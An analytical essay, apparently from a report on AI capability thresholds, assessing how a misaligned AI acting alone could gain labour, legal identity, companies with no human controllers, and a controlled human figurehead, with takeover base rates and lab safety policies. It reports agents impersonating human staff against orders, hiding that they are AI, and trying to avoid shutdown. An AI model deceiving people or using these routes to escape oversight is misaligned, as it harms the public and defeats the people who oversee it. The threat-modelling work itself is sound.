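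The number of profiles is a poor guide to how much work gets done. Soon after the launch, Landes reported in *Rent-a-Human* that a $40 errand to pick up a parcel had attracted 30 applicants but was still undone. Ars Technica's reporter "didn't make a single cent", according to the full title of *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). The founder's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator gives 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks, or four cents per user. These early figures suggest that many people will work for an AI, but that AIs commissioned very little work in those first weeks. The site may have improved since.

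The best-documented cases of AI agents hiring people come from Andon Labs, a safety start-up that puts agents in charge of real businesses to see how they fail. Fortune (2026) reports that its agents advertised jobs, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers, all without human help. An agent called Luna hired two full-time workers for a shop in San Francisco, and one called Mona hired two baristas for a café in Stockholm. These cases show that an AI can recruit strangers for ordinary work, but Andon Labs signed the leases, provided the money and is the staff's legal employer. An AI that had escaped human control would have no reputable company to back its recruiting.

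Managing the staff proved harder than hiring them. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, one of Luna's workers was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to check the policy, and humans then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a newer agent might have acted sooner.

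Both agents also made mistakes because they were not on site. Luna tried to hire a painter for the shopfront and picked one in Afghanistan. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Cameras and staff reports can make up for some of this, but then the AI depends on its staff to tell it the truth.

A dangerous AI could split a plan into errands that each look innocent, since a courier doesn't need to know what is in the box. It may not have to pay the people who run them. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) mentions a man who said that Meta's Muse agent had given his address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace and sent them to his home without his knowledge.

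Guarding and coercion are harder to disguise, because a guard told to keep the police out of a building, or a thug told to beat somebody, knows roughly what he is part of. An AI would hire from the same pool as criminal gangs and face the same risk of informers, and its employees could rob it without fear of a beating. It could threaten to expose their secrets, but that works only on people who would lose more from exposure than from obeying.

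### Robots

With robots, an AI would not need to find willing people, but at the end of 2026 robots were still poor at using their hands. Komando (2026) explains in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* that robots can't learn hand movements from the internet, so their makers buy footage of people doing housework. IBTimes UK's *Indian Factory Workers Wear GoPros to Train AI Robots* (2026) describes workers recording factory tasks for the same purpose. One AI lab does plumbing and electrical repairs for free so it can record them, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*.

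Companies would be unlikely to pay for videos of people washing dishes if their robots could already do general manual work. This evidence is indirect, and the same spending may eventually give robots that ability.

Drones can already watch a building, follow a person and kill, so machines are currently better substitutes for a human body in coercion than in laboratory work. An AI would still have to obtain the drones, and somebody would have to arm, charge and repair them.

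### Getting past identity checks

A legal identity lets a person own property, make contracts, use a bank and go to court. Banks have to check who their customers are, usually by asking for a passport or something similar. When a company opens an account, American banks generally have to identify at least one person who controls the company and anyone who owns 25% or more of it. The models that AISI tested in 2025 failed an identity check completely.

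Many systems don't check identity, though. Euronews reports that the AI Mona obtained the café's permits itself. It could apply for the outdoor seating permit on a Swedish police website because the form did not require BankID, Sweden's electronic identity. Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, adds that Mona enclosed a sketch of a street it had never seen and that the police sent it back for revision.

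An AI can also use the identity of somebody who has already passed the checks. Consumer agents now shop through their users' accounts. Landymore describes an investor whose agent put 72 eggs in an online shopping cart. He paid without noticing them, and as far as the shop could tell, he had bought the eggs himself. An agent can use such an account as if it were its own until the user checks his statement or cancels the card.

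An agent that took $5 a month from each of a million users would collect $60 million a year. But the money would have to go to an account in somebody's name, and a million identical thefts would be easy to trace once a few users complained.

### A company with nobody in it

An AI doesn't need to be a legal person if it can control one. The law professor Shawn Bayern pointed this out in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). An LLC, or limited liability company, is an American type of business whose owners can write most of its internal rules themselves, in a document called an operating agreement. Bayern's method has four steps:

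1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member, or owner.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any machines it runs on, to the company.
4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

The company can still own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, while the software makes its decisions. Only one state's courts would have to accept this arrangement, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state that registered it.

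The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected to the last step, arguing that courts would not let an LLC continue without members, partly because New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, replied that a definition doesn't override a statute's working rules. New York's rules allow an LLC to survive for a time after it loses its last member, and Virginia's allow one to start without members.

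Bayern also described ways to get the same result if Scherer is right. A founder could set up two companies that own each other, or he could pay 1,000 scattered strangers to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to promise always to vote no. At most 980 could then vote yes, so nobody could overrule the software. Somebody could also give the state a false member's name. These workarounds make the dispute over the statutes less important.

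The method has practical limits that matter more for a dangerous AI. A human founder has to cooperate or be tricked at the start. A company with no owners or managers has nobody to name on a bank's form, though Bayern suggested in 2014 that Bitcoin would let software do business without a bank. Regulators can seek to dissolve the company like any other. It also loses a lawsuit by default if it doesn't respond, so it needs a lawyer. A California law signed in September 2026 bars lawyers from leaving core tasks such as drafting briefs to AI, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), so a lawyer there would have to do some of the work personally.

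*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) argues that companies with no human controllers would greatly worsen the threat from AI. Such companies would be convenient for an AI, but criminals already hide behind companies whose official directors follow orders, and an AI with money could do the same. Bayern's method of forming companies without human controllers would be most useful to an AI that wanted to look law-abiding for years.

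Several states have passed laws against AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) shows that Tennessee's legislature had passed a similar bill by April 2026. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* explains that the laws in Idaho and Utah stop government bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person.

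Such laws probably would not block Bayern's method, because the legal person in it is the company, not the AI. *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition* reports that a bill in Ohio would deny AI systems legal rights as managers or property owners, which comes closer to blocking it. Even then, officials would have to find out that software was running the company, and operating agreements are normally private. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern says that statutes in Vermont and Wyoming, by contrast, would almost serve as safe harbours for his techniques.

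### Standing

Social standing makes people obey or trust someone before he has given them a reason to. A general has it with his soldiers, and Madoff had it with his investors. An AI can't buy standing the way it can hire a courier, because standing consists of what other people believe about a particular person or institution.

An AI can gain some kinds of social standing. It can earn a reputation for being right, as many AI systems have with the people who consult them daily. An organisation can also give an AI authority over its staff, as Andon Labs did. But no organisation can give an AI the presumed right to rule a country, and a long record of good advice doesn't create one either, just as patients' trust in a doctor doesn't extend to taking orders from the doctor about taxes.

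The agents at Andon Labs behaved as though being an AI was a handicap even in small matters. Mona wrote to Stockholm's alcohol licensing officials in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that they would answer a human faster. After the company told it to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name. Luna didn't mention in its job advertisements that an AI ran the shop, because it thought this would put off good applicants. Both cases show what the agents expected, but not how the officials or applicants would have reacted.

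A human figurehead, like the general or president who might be the public face of a coup for an AI, could give the AI the standing it lacks. Such an arrangement looks feasible in business, because Bayern's operating agreements turn a company's owners into "powerless figureheads" and courts would enforce the agreements. But no court would enforce a secret agreement between an AI and a president, so the AI would need some other way to control him.

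Some rulers have governed successfully through a figurehead, and others have failed. The Tokugawa shoguns, who had their own armies, governed Japan for more than 250 years while the emperors kept the formal authority. A coalition of rival lords finally overthrew the shoguns in the 1860s, acting in the emperor's name. In Peru, the Spaniards' puppet ruler, Manco Inca, rebelled against them within a few years.

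An AI without an army would have to control a figurehead by blackmailing him, being useful to him, or controlling what he knows. It might do the last of these better than a human adviser, because no adviser can write every briefing in a government, but one AI model could if all the ministries used it. The president might then never realise that he was a figurehead. But this would work only as long as he believed the briefings, and a single official with another source could contradict them. A figurehead is therefore a good substitute for standing while an AI is gaining power, but a less certain one afterwards.

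### What an AI has instead

AIs also have advantages that no human has, such as not needing to eat or sleep, though in practice they still break down. When two doctors tried to buy mugs at Luna's shop, Luna was offline and the human assistant wasn't authorized to take payment. The doctors received broken mugs after two weeks of emails.

Police can't arrest an AI. They can seize its computers and arrest its helpers, but a backup may survive the raid. Prosecutors might also struggle to convict a company with no people in it. Bayern asks whether fraud, which requires human intent, would be too hard to police in such cases, but does not answer the question.

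Prison, pain and disgrace deter many human criminals but may not deter an AI. The threat of shutdown could, even if the AI feels no fear, because almost any goal is harder to achieve after a shutdown. An agent called Cass, which the mathematician Hannah Fry set up as an experiment, tried to sell mugs to save itself, according to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026).

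Being hard to punish is also a disadvantage, because people are more willing to deal with somebody they can punish. A supplier, for example, gives credit to a customer it can sue. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises the AI that hires someone on RentAHuman as a person, so a cheated worker might have nobody obvious to sue. Escrow solves this problem for a $40 errand, but no equivalent service exists for officers who join a coup.

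Despite these advantages, an AI depends on chips, electricity and buildings. A human body uses about 100 watts. The 20 or so servers that a ten-terabyte model needs would draw roughly 200 kilowatts, as much as about 160 average American homes. If those servers ran 300 copies, each copy would use less than 700 watts, which is little power for a skilled worker. But a model of that size couldn't run on much less than the full 200 kilowatts, whereas a human fugitive can manage with a meal and a bed. Servers also break down, so an AI without a body needs people, or very good robots, to replace them if it is to keep running.

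### Do the two lists cancel?

An AI's advantages over human actors mostly increase how much work it can do, while the things it lacks stop it at particular steps. Running more copies of an AI that has no bank account, for example, does not give it one. An advantage can make up for something missing only where the AI can exchange one for the other, usually by earning money and paying somebody. It can get labour this way, and to a large extent legal identity, but hardly any of the social standing needed to rule.

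The balance therefore depends on the threat. The last column of the table below compares an AI acting alone at the end of 2026 with human actors of equal skill.

| Threat | What the AI lacks | What it has instead | Who is better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into networks and damaging them | Very little | Constant work, many copies, no fear of prison | The AI |
| Online fraud | An account to receive the money | Time to talk to thousands of victims at once | The AI, if it finds an accomplice with an account |
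| Hiding from governments | Somewhere to run, people to maintain it | Backups, quick copying | Unclear |
| Building a weapon of mass destruction | Hands, premises, materials | Research labour | The humans |
| Seizing and keeping a state | Rank, troops, public acceptance | Planning, persuasion, coordination between copies | The humans, by a long way |

Comparing an AI to an equally skilled ransomware gang may understate how dangerous the AI is, while comparing it to an equally skilled group of coup plotters may overstate the danger.

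One human helper could change several rows of the table. Almost any adult with a clean record could open accounts, register companies and sign for deliveries, and a second such helper would add little. In a coup, however, one general would be more useful than a thousand such helpers.

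## Successes, failures and survivorship bias

People remember Cortés and forget most of the adventurers who tried something similar and died. Most of the famous people used as benchmarks, other than the fraudsters and spies, became famous by winning. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing lessons from such cases without counting the failures. Political scientists call the underlying mistake "selecting on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they had the outcome one wants to explain.

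### Two probabilities

Suppose 120 groups have tried to seize a government. Of these, 100 were weak, with few followers and no official posts, and 20 were strong.

| Group | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 5 | 5% | One third |
| Strong | 20 | 10 | 50% | Two thirds |

Weak groups failed 19 times out of 20, but a historian who studies only the 15 winners will find that a third of them were weak, and may conclude that weakness is not much of an obstacle. That third is the probability that a successful group was weak. Setting a capability threshold requires the probability that a weak group succeeds, which is 5%, because the threshold is about what an AI of a certain ability could achieve and not about what past winners were like.

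Bayes's rule connects the two:

P(success | weak) = P(weak | success) × P(success) / P(weak) = (1/3 × 15/120) / (100/120) = 5%

The list of winners gives only the one-third figure. The other two terms depend on how many groups tried. The list would show the same five weak winners whether only five weak groups had ever tried (a 100% success rate) or 5,000 had (a 0.1% success rate).

The political scientist Robert Pape's research on suicide terrorism had this problem. He collected all 188 suicide attacks from 1980 to 2001, found that nearly all were meant to make a democracy withdraw its troops from the attackers' homeland, and warned that occupying more countries might produce more terrorists. Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008) objected in *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* that his data contained no other kind of attack. They counted 178 of the 188 as responses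 to occupation, but there were 4,155 terrorist attacks in total during the period, and Pape had not recorded the motives for the other attacks.

If none of the non-suicide attacks were responses to occupation, then every attack against an occupier was a suicide attack, compared with 0.3% of attacks with other motives. If all of them were, then 4% of attacks against an occupier were suicide attacks, compared with 100% of attacks with other motives. Pape's data are therefore consistent with occupation greatly increasing the risk and with occupation greatly decreasing it. (Ashworth and colleagues give the largest possible increase as 0.944, but their formula gives 0.997.) Pape rejected the charge of biased selection in *Methods and Findings in the Study of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), and Ashworth and colleagues replied that his data were consistent with "essentially any view" of the risk. The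 arithmetic supports Ashworth and colleagues, but only on the narrow question of what the 188 cases can show by themselves.

The number of attempts matters for reassuring claims too. "Nobody this weak has ever succeeded" means little if hardly anybody this weak has tried. Even after 20 attempts without a success, the true success rate could easily be 10%, since 20 attempts at that rate would all fail about 12% of the time.

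### Possible, likely, and the reason why

One real success is enough to show that an actor with few resources can succeed, even if the case was selected because it succeeded. Showing that such actors are likely to succeed requires counting the failures as well.

Explaining success also requires studying failures, particularly failures by people who had the same skill. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) points out that studying only successful countries shows what they have in common, which is "only half the information needed". The other half is whether the unsuccessful countries lacked it.

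Geddes's main example is the belief that repressing trade unions helps poor countries grow. Scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments kept workers under control. Geddes scored developing countries on repression from 1 to 4 and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted statistically for 56% of the differences in growth among East Asian countries but only 7% across the developing world, where the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly, if anything. She cautions that such a simple test can't disprove the theory. But unions had been just as repressed in countries that stagnated, which scholars couldn't have discovered by studying only the fast growers.

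Geddes also tested an argument by the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who had studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and concluded that foreign military pressure contributed to almost all revolutionary crises. In Latin American countries with the social structure that Skocpol considered necessary, she found eight serious military defeats, only one of which led to a revolution within 20 years. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without any such defeat, but these cases are weaker evidence against Skocpol because Geddes used a stricter standard for foreign pressure than Skocpol had.

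Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, makes the same criticism of business books. Krakovsky (2004) reports that Denrell tells his students that all successful executives brush their teeth. When a speaker described people who had founded several companies as unusually persistent and good at winning over sceptics, Denrell thought that these qualities were also necessary "in order to fail spectacularly", since a bad project loses far more money if its founder won't give up and keeps finding backers.

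Risk-taking is especially likely to look like a virtue. Suppose a bold plan makes one adventurer in ten a ruler and kills the other nine, while a cautious plan keeps everyone alive and makes nobody a ruler. Every ruler will then have been bold, but so will everyone who died. Denrell adds that people call the same behaviour visionary after it succeeds and reckless after it fails. Cortés is called daring for scuttling most of his ships so that his men could not turn back, while Narváez's decision to leave his ships behind and march into Florida is called a blunder.

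Kokotajlo guesses that cunning explains the Spanish conquests. Cortés and Pizarro were both cunning, but to show that cunning made the difference, we would need evidence that the leaders who failed were less cunning. De Soto learned the method from Pizarro and still failed, which is evidence against that guess.

Studies of successes are still useful. Geddes calls them ideal for working out in detail how something happens and for suggesting possible causes. A defender who wants to know which steps of a coup to block can learn a great deal from one that succeeded, even without knowing how many others failed.

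### Hidden successes and missing attempts

Survivorship bias makes conquests and coups look easier than they are. Theft, fraud and espionage often look harder than they are, because the record consists largely of people who were caught.

If ten more weak actors in the earlier example had succeeded without anyone noticing that they had tried, the weak group's true success rate would be 15 out of 110, or 14%, nearly three times the recorded rate. The error can be this large because successes were rare.

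Soviet espionage in the 1940s gives some idea of how many spies ordinary detection misses. American codebreakers in the Venona project deciphered some of the telegrams between Soviet intelligence officers and Moscow. In *Venona*, Haynes and Klehr (2017) count 349 people in the United States whom the telegrams identify as having had a covert relationship with Soviet intelligence. Herbig's database lists only 209 people for the seven decades that followed. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because a covert relationship is a broader category and the Soviet Union had unusually many American sympathisers in the 1940s. But the codebreakers read only a fraction of the traffic, so even 349 is probably too low.

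The record also omits people who could have done great harm and never tried. Thousands of microbiologists know far more than Aum Shinrikyo's members did, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. Aum's failures show what a murderous group with little expertise could do, but hardly any murderous group of experts has existed outside a government for comparison. An AI with an expert's knowledge and Aum's intentions would combine traits that have rarely occurred together, so a low success rate among past terrorists would be poor evidence that it would fail.

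People who do try may also have picked a favourable moment, as coup plotters tend to. Their success rate is then higher than it would be for equally able people who acted at a random time. The people who never try can therefore bias a base rate in either direction, depending on whether they lacked malice or opportunity.

### Nobody has taken over the world

No person, army or state has ever ruled the whole world, so there are no successes to study for the largest harm that people fear from AI. Anyone who claims that an AI with the abilities of some human actor could take over the world therefore has to extrapolate from smaller feats, such as taking over a country, and explain why the rest of the world would not stop an AI that had got that far.

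The lack of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Few rulers have seriously tried to conquer the world, and historians would disagree about which ones to count. Suppose ten tried, each with a one in four chance of success. All ten would still fail about 6% of the time. Ten failures are enough to rule out world conquest being easy for a great power, but too few to tell whether the chance of success is one in ten or one in a million.

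The fact that no one has conquered the world is less informative than what stopped the people who got furthest. Alexander the Great died at 32, and his generals fought over his empire. The Mongol Empire, the largest ever on a single landmass, broke up among Genghis Khan's descendants. Coalitions of other states defeated Napoleon and Hitler. Some of these obstacles would be weaker for an AI, since it wouldn't die of a fever or leave quarrelling heirs, although its copies might come to disagree. But it could still face a coalition, and its opponents would have AIs of their own.

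### Trying again

In tests, at least, researchers can count an AI's failures as easily as its successes. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. Setting a capability threshold requires knowing the chance of success at a given level of ability. A test like this provides that probability, but only for the simulated network.

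An AI can also make many more attempts than a human group. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 14 independent attempts have a 51% chance of producing at least one success. A low success rate per attempt can therefore still be alarming when an actor can make a hundred attempts.

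But attempts by copies of one model are seldom independent in this sense. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when attempts are correlated, the formula gives "an upper bound, not a prediction". If an AI has a 5% chance of success against every target, 14 attempts on one target give it the full 51% chance of at least one success. If it instead has a 50% chance per attempt against one target in ten and no chance against the rest, its average success rate is still 5%. But 14 attempts, or even a thousand, on a randomly chosen target would then produce a success only 10% of the time.

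*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same effect in language models. On any one problem that a model can sometimes solve, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average failure rate across many problems falls much more slowly, because the hardest problems make up more and more of the remaining failures.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) measured how much retries help on 250 tasks in which agents had to find and repair security flaws in real software. Each agent had four attempts at every task.

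| Model | Success on one attempt | At least one success in four | Four independent attempts would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 98.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 98.4% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on 138 tasks and failed every time on 68, so retrying mattered for only 44. Part of this correlation between attempts at the same task may come from safety filters, because the benchmark counts a refusal as a failure and a model may refuse the same task each time. The tasks also involve defence, so the agents had to fix every flaw, whereas an attacker needs to find only one.

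Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. The three leading agents together solved 226 of the tasks, compared with 198 for the best one alone, though they also had three times as many attempts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

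Success sometimes depends almost entirely on which model is attacking. On AISI's Zero Energy network, GPT-6.2 Astra always got in and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Running more copies of the older model might not have helped, and its failure rate did not predict the newer model's.

An attacker can avoid much of the correlation between attempts by changing targets. In the example where one target in ten is vulnerable, an AI that attacks 14 different targets once each gets back to a 51% chance of breaking into at least one. This suits a criminal AI that wants money and doesn't care whose. It doesn't help an AI that needs to get into one particular laboratory or take over the world, because it has no other target to switch to.

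Failed attempts also warn the defenders, an effect missing from simulated networks without active defenders. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each failure has a 50% chance of leading the defenders to find the attacker and remove it permanently. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5), or just under 10%. An AI with many copies could get around this by making all its attempts at once, before anyone had time to react, but it would then be unable to learn from its mistakes. A single failed takeover attempt might lead governments to shut down every copy they could find.

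### Choosing cases fairly

Anyone calculating a base rate has to decide whether to count attempts that had no chance of success. The political scientists James Mahoney and Gary Goertz proposed a Possibility Principle, quoted in *Appendix F* of a later study, which holds that "only cases where the outcome of interest is possible" should count as failures. Kokotajlo in effect relied on this principle when he excluded the Spanish parties that found no empire to conquer.

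Whether he was right to do so depends on the question. Those parties belong in the count if the question is how often a small force that sets out to conquer something succeeds, since their leaders didn't know what they would find, but not if it is how often a small force beats an empire. An AI planning a takeover might face the same uncertainty as those leaders.

A fair count could proceed as follows:

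1. Write the question as a success rate, for example: of all the groups of fewer than 1,000 people that tried to seize a government by force, how many still held it a year later?
2. Define an attempt without referring to how it ended, and decide whether hopeless attempts count, before looking at any cases.
3. Include every case that fits the definition. If there are too many, choose among them at random, as Geddes recommends.
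4. Record each actor's skill and endowment separately, where possible from evidence that predates the outcome, so that hindsight doesn't turn recklessness into vision.
5. Estimate how many successes and how many failures are missing from the record, and give a range instead of a single figure.
6. Repeat the count with another reasonable definition. If the answer changes a great deal, use the cases only to show what is possible.
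7. Before applying the rate to an AI, ask how many separate targets it could attack, and how many failures it could survive.

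## How AI safety policies name human actors in their thresholds

AI companies have no base rate for the harm they fear when they decide whether to release a model. Several have published policies that set capability thresholds in advance and list the safeguards each threshold requires. Many of these thresholds refer to a person or a team, such as a novice, an expert or the company's own research staff. If the comparison is vague, neither the company nor outsiders can tell when the company has to act.

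### The actors in the documents

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its version of July 2026, covers weapons, automated research and misaligned AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement. Their main clauses about human actors are:

| Company | Threshold | Human actor | What the AI does |
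|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known types of chemical or biological weapon | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Helps them |
| Anthropic | New types of such weapon | One of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be hundreds | Takes the specialist's place in a well-funded human team |
| Anthropic | AI research | All its research scientists and engineers | Replaces them at a competitive cost |
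| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, High | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Helps the novice |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert | Helps the expert create a new threat, or does all the work without people |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement, High | A strong mid-career research engineer | Is worth one such assistant to every OpenAI researcher |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* adds harmful manipulation to a similar list of dangers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* defines its thresholds, called "critical capability levels", as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. In the September 2025 version, the level for weapons concerned a model that could help actors with low to medium resources. A level for AI research concerned a model that could do the work of any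 Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is less specific about people. It describes the main risks and leaves companies to define their own levels. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the code's phrase for one cyber offence risk, "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". The phrase doesn't specify which actors or how much lower the barriers must be.

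In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold to its safety policy for AI that could substantially improve the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs", and another for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research (Anthropic, 2026). Neither is in the July 2026 policy, which mentions states mainly as attackers who might steal or misuse a model. The threshold about states would have been hard to apply, since Iraq's failed nuclear programme and South Africa's successful one could both count as moderately resourced.

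### Helping an actor and equalling one

Most of the weapons clauses describe an AI that helps people, while most of the research clauses describe one that can do people's jobs. An AI can therefore meet one kind of clause and fall far short of the other.

Suppose a weapon takes ten steps to make. A novice can manage six of them, all physical, and an AI can do or explain the other four. The AI has crossed a "helps a novice" threshold, even though it can't do the six physical steps itself, because the novice can now make a weapon he couldn't have made alone.

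Judging an AI by how much it helps a person can also understate its danger. An AI as good as an expert hacker may be of little help to an expert hacker, who already knows most of what it could tell him. But if it can act alone, it is equivalent to an additional expert whom nobody had to recruit and whom anyone with enough chips can copy.

A threshold based on how much an AI helps people is therefore of little use for judging an AI that acts alone, and the safeguards attached to it may be the wrong ones for that case. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous questions can stop a novice, but not a model that attacks a network without being asked.

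The companies also consider AIs that act alone, but mostly without comparing them to people. OpenAI lists "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out something like a serious cyberattack without human direction, as a research category with no High or Critical level of its own. Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets. To meet it, such an AI needs only a "moderate capacity" for acting on its own and for subterfuge. The threshold depends more on how much people rely on the AI and what it can access than on its skill. This fits the record of human spies, whose access usually mattered more than their talent.

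### OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI's cyber levels name no human actor. A model is High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real operations. It is Critical if it can do either of two harder things without human help:

- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many "hardened" (well-defended) critical systems, and develop working attacks that use them; or
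- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges (practice break-ins) rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November 2025. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model might reach the High capability level. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

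The next step took about six months. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out the evidence. By then OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag test, because its models' scores had reached the ceiling. The replacements included these:

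| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what a program does without its source code (best of four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking software like that used to contain OpenAI's own models | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Irregular's challenges on real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

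Astra also scored 100% on a test of turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. OpenAI suspected that this score was too high, because Astra's training data probably described some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and got in using a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after the training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

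The most direct evidence came from attacks on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Astra received the source code, ordinary research tools and a goal. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but gave no advice. After 29 hours Astra had broken out of the browser, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public release. In the operating system attack, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and took full control within 12 hours.

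These results fit the wording of the Critical level only loosely, and a stricter reader could have left Astra at High. The level requires success against "many" hardened systems, but the results cover only two, a browser and an operating system. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so OpenAI and Irregular must have meant different things by "hardened" or tested targets with different defences.

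OpenAI had a good reason to choose the higher level anyway. It treats test results as a lower bound, since longer runs or better tools might bring out more ability, and mistaking a Critical model for a High one would be more dangerous than the reverse. The rating is therefore a cautious judgement rather than a measurement. OpenAI compares Astra's cyber results with those of its previous model but not with those of human hackers, so they don't show how Astra compares with any human team, and readers have to place it on RAND's scale themselves.

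Astra's Critical rating had less drastic consequences than the framework's text suggests. Under the framework, OpenAI should halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in one type of training, prompted partly by the Hugging Face attack, and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after deciding that its new security requirements were in place, and declared Astra Critical four days later. The company itself judged when the model had crossed the threshold and when the safeguards were good enough to continue.

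### Testing against a human baseline

In biology, OpenAI does compare its models with people. Four written tests stand in for the High level:

| Test | Human baseline | Score to beat | GPT-6 Astra | If refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing problems in virology experiments | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory procedures | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
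| Tacit knowledge | The experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished procedures | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct to avoid underrating a model that can answer but refuses. On that basis Astra passed three of the four tests, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High.

The High level is defined by whether a model can help novices, but none of these four tests includes a novice. The tests measure whether the model knows what experts know, and OpenAI infers that it could pass this knowledge on to novices. This inference is doubtful because the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices from using mid-2025 models. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

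The human baselines also come from small groups. In all but the tacit knowledge test, the score to beat is roughly that of an expert who does better than 80% of the group. In a group of 12, that score depends on the third- and fourth-best members. If the 12 were a random sample of such scientists, the third-best could easily rank anywhere from the 56th to the 93rd percentile of the whole profession, so a different 12 might have set a noticeably different score.

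"Expert" also covers very different people. Some of the virologists who wrote and reviewed the questions in the first test were still working on their PhDs. The 19 scientists in the second test had PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons refers to perhaps a few hundred people in the world. A model could outperform most scientists with PhDs and still be no substitute for one of those few hundred, and a written test that ordinary scientists can take may not show the difference.

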